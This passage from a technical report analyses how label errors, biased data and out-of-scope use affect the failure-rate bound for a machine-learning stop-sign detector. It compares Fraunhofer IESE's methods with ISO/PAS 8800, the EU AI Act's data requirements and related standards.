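| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
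| Out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Out-of-scope use and runtime check | 0.0021 | 0.0011 | 0.0007 |
| Out-of-scope use, runtime check and GPS check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 |

In the second row, one wrong label in a thousand reduces the permitted number of misses from about 105 to about 25. Wrong labels in a wrapper's calibration data can hide errors in the same way, so if 0.1% of a group's labels were wrong, the group's bound would rise from 0.2% to 0.3%.

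### Weak points in the calculation

At a label-fault rate of 0.002, the label term uses up the whole target even in the basic case. Even a test with no misses would not be enough, because its upper bound would still be about 0.0001. Teams with ordinary hand-labelled data may well face this problem, since research cited in the poster found pervasive label errors in the test sets of machine-learning benchmarks.

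The label term is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every wrong label hides a miss. If a labeller clicks the wrong button on a clear image of a stop sign but the model recognises the sign, the wrong label hides no miss. If the model missed only a tenth of the wrongly labelled signs, the true effect would be 0.0001 instead of 0.001, but a team would need evidence to use the lower figure.

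The label-fault rate is difficult to measure this precisely. To show with 99.99% confidence that it is below 0.001, a team would have to relabel about 9,200 random images without finding a fault. For the stop-sign test, the team could not draw these images from the test dataset alone, because it contains only images labelled as showing a stop sign, and the overlooked signs are in images labelled as having none. If 1% of all images show a stop sign and labellers overlook 0.1% of those signs, only about one image in 100,000 contains an overlooked sign.

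The out-of-scope rate, p_OOS, depends partly on expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating it from records of where vehicles have driven and how often signs have changed, and letting it grow over time. They accept that statistics alone usually cannot provide the rate, and they ask experts to be sufficiently pessimistic. An error in p_OOS matters because nearly all of it is added to the result. If the true rate were 0.002 instead of 0.0005, out-of-scope use alone would use up the target unless the vehicle detected some of it.

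The example for the runtime check is inconsistent with the rest of the calculation. A model that missed 200 of 100,000 signs would have an upper bound of about 0.0026 and would fail even the loosest limit in the table. A better model would produce fewer misses, leaving less data for measuring the check. If the check caught 21 of 50 misses, almost the same share as before, the lower bound on its detection rate would be only about 0.18. The formula also has no penalty for false warnings. A check that marked every outcome as doubtful would catch every miss but leave the vehicle of little use.

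A smaller problem is that the bounds on the miss rate and the detection rate each hold with 99.99% confidence, but are guaranteed to hold together with only 99.98% confidence. A team can correct this by calculating each at 99.995%. The formula for the runtime check also omits a factor of (1 − p_OOS) from the credit for detected misses, which makes the result slightly too low, by about 3 in 10 million in the example.

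### Biased and incomplete data

The formula has no term for unrepresentative test data. In 2022, Kläs and colleagues planned to extend it to "biased and incomplete datasets", but IESE does not appear to have published such an extension. The poster lists representative inputs as a claim that developers must support, but gives no number for any remaining bias. Jöckel and colleagues did not add one either in their 2023 paper on pyAC, where they placed the search for label faults in the ALARP branch.

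There is a simple bound on the effect of bias, but it is too weak to help. Let δ be the largest difference between how often any set of inputs occurs in the dataset and how often it occurs in use. The miss rate in use is at most the miss rate for the dataset's mix of inputs plus δ. If 5% of the test images show rain but it rains in 10% of real cases, δ is at least 0.05, which is 25 times the whole target.

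The effect is usually much smaller. Suppose the model misses 0.1% of signs in dry weather and 0.5% in rain. The measured miss rate would be 0.12%, and the rate in use would be 0.14%. Weighting the conditions by their frequency in use would correct this difference, but the safety argument would also need a bound on the miss rate in each condition, which takes thousands of images per condition. The groups in an uncertainty wrapper could provide the bounds, and a probabilistic model of the scope, such as Wiesbrock's, could provide the frequencies.

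If a dataset has no examples of a condition, the cautious assumption is that the model always fails in that condition. If snow-covered signs were missing from the dataset and made up 0.1% of the signs encountered in use, they would account for half the failure rate that the target allows.

Researchers elsewhere have started to measure representativeness directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares the distribution of features in a set of test scenarios with their distribution in the domain where the system will operate. Such a measure could show the size of the mismatch, but a team would still need to know how the miss rate depends on those features to turn the mismatch into a term in the stop-sign formula.

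### Detecting use outside the scope

Kläs and colleagues count the GPS check in their calculation but recommend against counting learned out-of-scope detectors, which judge whether current inputs resemble those used in development. Developers can measure how often a detector raises a false alarm on a representative sample of in-scope inputs, but they cannot measure how often it would miss out-of-scope inputs, because no sample represents everything outside the scope. For example, a detector may find every image of a foreign sign in one dataset and still overlook a German sign design introduced next year. Kläs and colleagues still advise developers to use these detectors as a last line of defence.

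SafeML, a monitoring method that IESE helped to develop, belongs to this type. During development, it records the distribution of features in the training data. In use, it collects a batch of inputs and calculates the statistical distance between their distribution and the recorded one. One such measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system can reject the model's outcomes or call an operator. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) states that the method assumes a comprehensive and representative dataset. SafeML therefore cannot compensate for a biased one. If the training data contains no snow, SafeML may raise an alarm in winter even though snow is within the system's intended scope.

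In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) replaced the yes/no decision with a value between 0 and 1. They mixed clean and artificially corrupted traffic sign images in varying proportions and fitted a curve that predicts a batch's error rate from its statistical distance. A continuous value suits the uncertainty wrapper, and it lets developers set a stricter threshold where mistakes are more dangerous, such as near a school.

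With a threshold of 0.5 and the same fog and frost effects as in calibration, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version rejected 11 batches, none wrongly, and missed one that it should have rejected. When the researchers combined frost with snow instead, it rejected 14 batches, seven of them wrongly, and missed three. They caution that this behaviour may not carry over to other data.

IESE later tried the estimate on entirely different datasets in *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024). Ten batches of German traffic signs scored at most 0.11, while ten batches of house numbers scored at least 0.88. In a second, harder test with a person detector trained on everyday photographs, batches of similar photographs scored at most 0.15 and batches of city street scenes scored between 0.43 and 0.47. The scores clearly separated the two groups, but the 0.5 threshold from the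 2023 experiment would have accepted all ten batches of street scenes. A threshold of 0.3 would have caught them, but a developer would have needed the street scenes or similar data to know that.

The estimate also differs from the probability s in the wrapper because it predicts how often the model will be wrong in a batch, not how likely the vehicle is to be outside its scope. Its calibration treats fog as out-of-scope data, whereas IESE's traffic-sign wrapper treats haze as an input quality problem within the scope. A developer who combined the two without resolving this difference could count the same fog twice.

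In the traffic sign experiments, each batch contained 50 images, so the method cannot judge a single unfamiliar sign as the vehicle approaches it. It is better suited to lasting changes, such as a camera that has slowly gone out of focus. The curve has no confidence bound on missed out-of-scope use, so neither SafeML nor the continuous estimate contributes to p_detectOOS in the stop-sign calculation.

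## How the requirements compare with ISO/PAS 8800 and other rules

The stop-sign calculation shows how wrong labels reduce the number of misses a test can allow. Standards and laws also set requirements for data, but most let developers decide how many defects are acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 is the most relevant document for a component in a car.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and its status

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, covers AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds and deals mainly with machine learning. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full International Standard.

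ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends two older standards for AI. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a short circuit or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, for example when a working camera and neural network miss a stop sign in fog. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models. ISO 26262 still covers the complete vehicle function, all elements without AI, and the parts of the AI system that are not models.

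ISO is already replacing ISO/PAS 8800. It marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026, although the document remains available. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two parts of a successor series, both planned as full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms, and *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can refine these requirements for machine learning, so detailed data requirements may also come later. In June 2026, the responsible working group also began a technical report, which the German standards institute DIN lists as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

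There appears to be no published evidence that IESE helped to write ISO/PAS 8800 or influenced it. Its sister institute Fraunhofer IKS had a leading role, according to IKS's *AI regulation and AI standardization*, and IKS's former scientific director Simon Burton helped lead the work. In 2022, Kläs and colleagues at IESE cited the project only as one that was considering assurance cases. IESE has worked on other standards. *Which laws, standards, and research initiatives exist* (Adler and Feth, 2020) mentions its place on the review committee for UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, and in a working group of the German standards body DKE. The list does not mention ISO/PAS 8800, but it dates from more than four years before that document was published.

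### What the data clause requires

Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 concerns data. According to the public table of contents, it covers the safety analysis of datasets, then their requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for the British Standards Institution (BSI), restates the binding requirements. Developers must:

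- define a lifecycle for their datasets, and revise the data when safety requirements change or problems appear in use;
- identify the properties that the data needs for safety;
- analyse possible dataset insufficiencies, their causes and whether they could violate a safety requirement;
- write dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate these insufficiencies;
- trace the dataset requirements to the safety requirements for the AI system.

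Suppose a component has to recognise stop signs at night. The analysis might find that the dataset has few night images, and the team would then require a minimum number. Verification checks whether the dataset meets that minimum. Validation checks whether the dataset suits its intended use. A dataset can pass verification and fail validation, for instance if nobody thought to require images of snow.

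*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, lists nine properties taken from the standard: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), a study led by engineers at NVIDIA, also includes completeness and representativeness among the standard's data properties.

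The lifecycle resembles the one IESE proposed in 2023, but IESE's also includes an estimate of the remaining defects. Verification, by contrast, checks whether a dataset meets its written requirements. Those requirements could include a limit on label faults, but the team would have to choose the limit.

### Two attempts to apply the clause

Hawkins illustrates the requirements with a road-sign detector for the UK. It must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. From this and other safety requirements, Hawkins derives five for the data:

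- The images must be sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's camera.
- They must show only signs found on UK roads.
- Each box drawn around a sign must contain the whole sign, even if something partly hides it.
- There must be equally many examples of each sign.
- The data must include every viable combination of certain conditions.

These are Hawkins's examples and not part of the standard. They are based on relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, which match the criteria in AMLAS, earlier guidance on machine-learning safety that Hawkins co-wrote. In 2022, Kläs and colleagues criticised AMLAS and similar proposals for either assuming that the dataset was appropriate or asking developers to document its defects. None of the proposals they reviewed estimated the defects and included them in the model's measured performance.

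Covering every combination of conditions can take a lot of data. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 if each of the 43 sign classes needs all of them. The example dataset has about 52,000 images. Some combinations are impossible, but most of the others would have too few images for a useful bound on the failure rate.

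The images come from Germany, so Hawkins removes signs that do not exist in the UK and checks that the cameras are comparable. These steps may satisfy the written requirements, but they do not make the images representative in IESE's sense, because they do not add missing British signs or show how often British drivers encounter each sign in rain or darkness.

For the final check, people outside the development team create a separate dataset with extra images of extreme conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Their independence helps keep the data unseen, and the extra images help find weaknesses. But the team would have to weight the images before using them to estimate the failure rate on the road.

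The Qualcomm paper offers a more systematic way to find insufficiencies. In one of its four methods, a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers apply words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a dataset. For example, applying "no" to pedestrians at night shows that the dataset may contain none. In another, fault tree analysis, they start from a hazard and work backwards to possible causes in the data.

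Abbaspour and colleagues also give sample requirements with numbers, such as a test dataset of at least 2,200 frames and training and validation datasets of at least 10,000 fully annotated images. A dataset can meet the annotation requirement even if some of its labels are wrong.

The engineers set the numbers themselves and do not derive them from a failure rate. By IESE's method, the 2,200 frames would be too few to show that a model meets the 0.2% target miss rate in IESE's example. Even if every frame showed a different stop sign and the model missed none, the upper bound on the miss rate at 99.99% confidence would be about 0.42%.

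### Comparison by requirement

According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because the uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly. The document instead helps developers build an assurance argument for each project. It includes a clause on the role of quantitative targets, but neither Hawkins nor Abbaspour and colleagues report a numerical limit for any requirement in this table.

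| Requirement | What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for, according to published accounts | What IESE's methods could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen data | Independence: no information leaks between datasets | Splits that keep each recorded series together |
| Representativeness | A listed data property | A comparison with the frequencies in use, but no term for remaining bias |
| Coverage | Completeness: data for the whole input space and safety-critical scenarios | Simulated images of rare conditions |
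| Correct labels | Accuracy and correctness are listed data properties | A search for wrong labels, and a label-fault rate for the safety calculation |
| Scope compliance | A defined input space, known limitations and safety measures in use | An estimated out-of-scope rate and checks such as GPS |
| Uncertainty at runtime | Technical safety measures in use; no known duty to state an error probability for each input | An uncertainty wrapper with a bound for each input |

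The Qualcomm paper's idea of independence goes beyond keeping neighbouring video frames together. Abbaspour and colleagues also object to training and test data that come only from the same streets, weather and traffic. They cite research on two public mapping datasets in which the training and test data covered the same places. When researchers separated the data by location, measured performance dropped significantly. Keeping each journey in either the training or the test data would not have prevented the overlap, because two journeys can follow the same road.

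Representativeness is harder to compare because people use the word in two ways. In interviews for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), practitioners used it to mean coverage of the situations in which a system must behave safely, whereas IESE's definition concerns frequencies. One participant worked with vehicle fleets' crash data, which did not cover the most severe crashes because they destroyed the recording hardware. Anyone writing a requirement for "representative" data therefore needs to state which meaning they intend.

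Priyadershi and colleagues interpret the clause on technical safety measures as requiring a signal that can detect anomalies and is fast enough to use while driving. An out-of-scope detector such as SafeML might provide this signal for gradual changes. The uncertainty wrapper would give more specific evidence because it assesses each input separately.

ISO/PAS 8800 and IESE's calculation both leave out how to derive the safety targets they start from. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that they have not done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. Kläs and colleagues likewise start from an existing target for the whole safety function.

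### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The article would not apply directly to the stop-sign component, because the Act leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle-approval law. However, the European Commission has to take Article 10 into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components under that law.

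As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 10 yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 10. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary standards first.

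Those standards may not specify what level of quality is sufficient. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, examine the Act's related requirement for "an appropriate level of accuracy". They expect the coming European standard on accuracy to prescribe procedures but leave the main choices, including thresholds, to the companies developing the systems.

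The phrase "to the best extent possible" resembles the ALARP branch of IESE's assurance case, because both concern what a developer can reasonably do. A team might correct every label fault it can find and still have 0.3% of its labels wrong. It could argue that it had met Article 10, but it could not use IESE's formula to support the 0.2% target.

### ISO/IEC 5259 and the German catalogue

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for analytics and machine learning in any industry. Its parts include terminology, quality measures, a process framework and governance, and BSI lists a sixth part from 2026. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) quotes the series' definition that data has quality if it meets the organisation's own requirements for a specific context. If a company requires 98% correct labels, a dataset with 2% wrong labels meets that requirement, even though 2% would be ten times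 the whole safety target in the stop-sign calculation.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security offers more detailed help with measurement. Its Quaidal catalogue for training data lists ten quality criteria, including representativeness and diversity, and 143 metrics and methods for assessing them, according to heise online's *Data quality*. The office published it to turn requirements such as those of the AI Act into practical steps. IESE's work on test data complements the catalogue.

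### How many defects are acceptable

Choosing a metric does not establish which values are acceptable. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) tests whether data for an aircraft system is representative. The researchers first check that each part of the operational design domain contains enough data. They then compare distributions, partly with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Their ranges for interpreting the result are still qualitative. They think a formal certification argument would first require limits tied to each parameter's importance for safety.

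The stop-sign example shows why a general limit on divergence would be difficult to set. It rains in 5% of the test images but in 10% of real cases, which gives a divergence of about 0.017. When the model missed 0.1% of signs in dry weather and 0.5% in rain, this mismatch was harmless, because the measured and real miss rates were both below the 0.2% target. If the model instead misses 2% of signs in rain, the measured rate is 0.195% but the real one is 0.29%. The divergence is unchanged, but the model now meets the target only on the test set.

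The acceptable rate of label faults also depends on the model. If a model has no recorded misses on 100,000 test images, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 0.01%, and IESE's basic formula allows 0.19% label faults. With about 105 misses, the bound is 0.15%, and the formula allows only 0.05%. A team would have to relabel about 18,400 randomly chosen images without finding a fault to show with 99.99% confidence that the rate of label faults is below 0.05%. A standard could still require developers to justify their limit this way without setting the same number for everyone.
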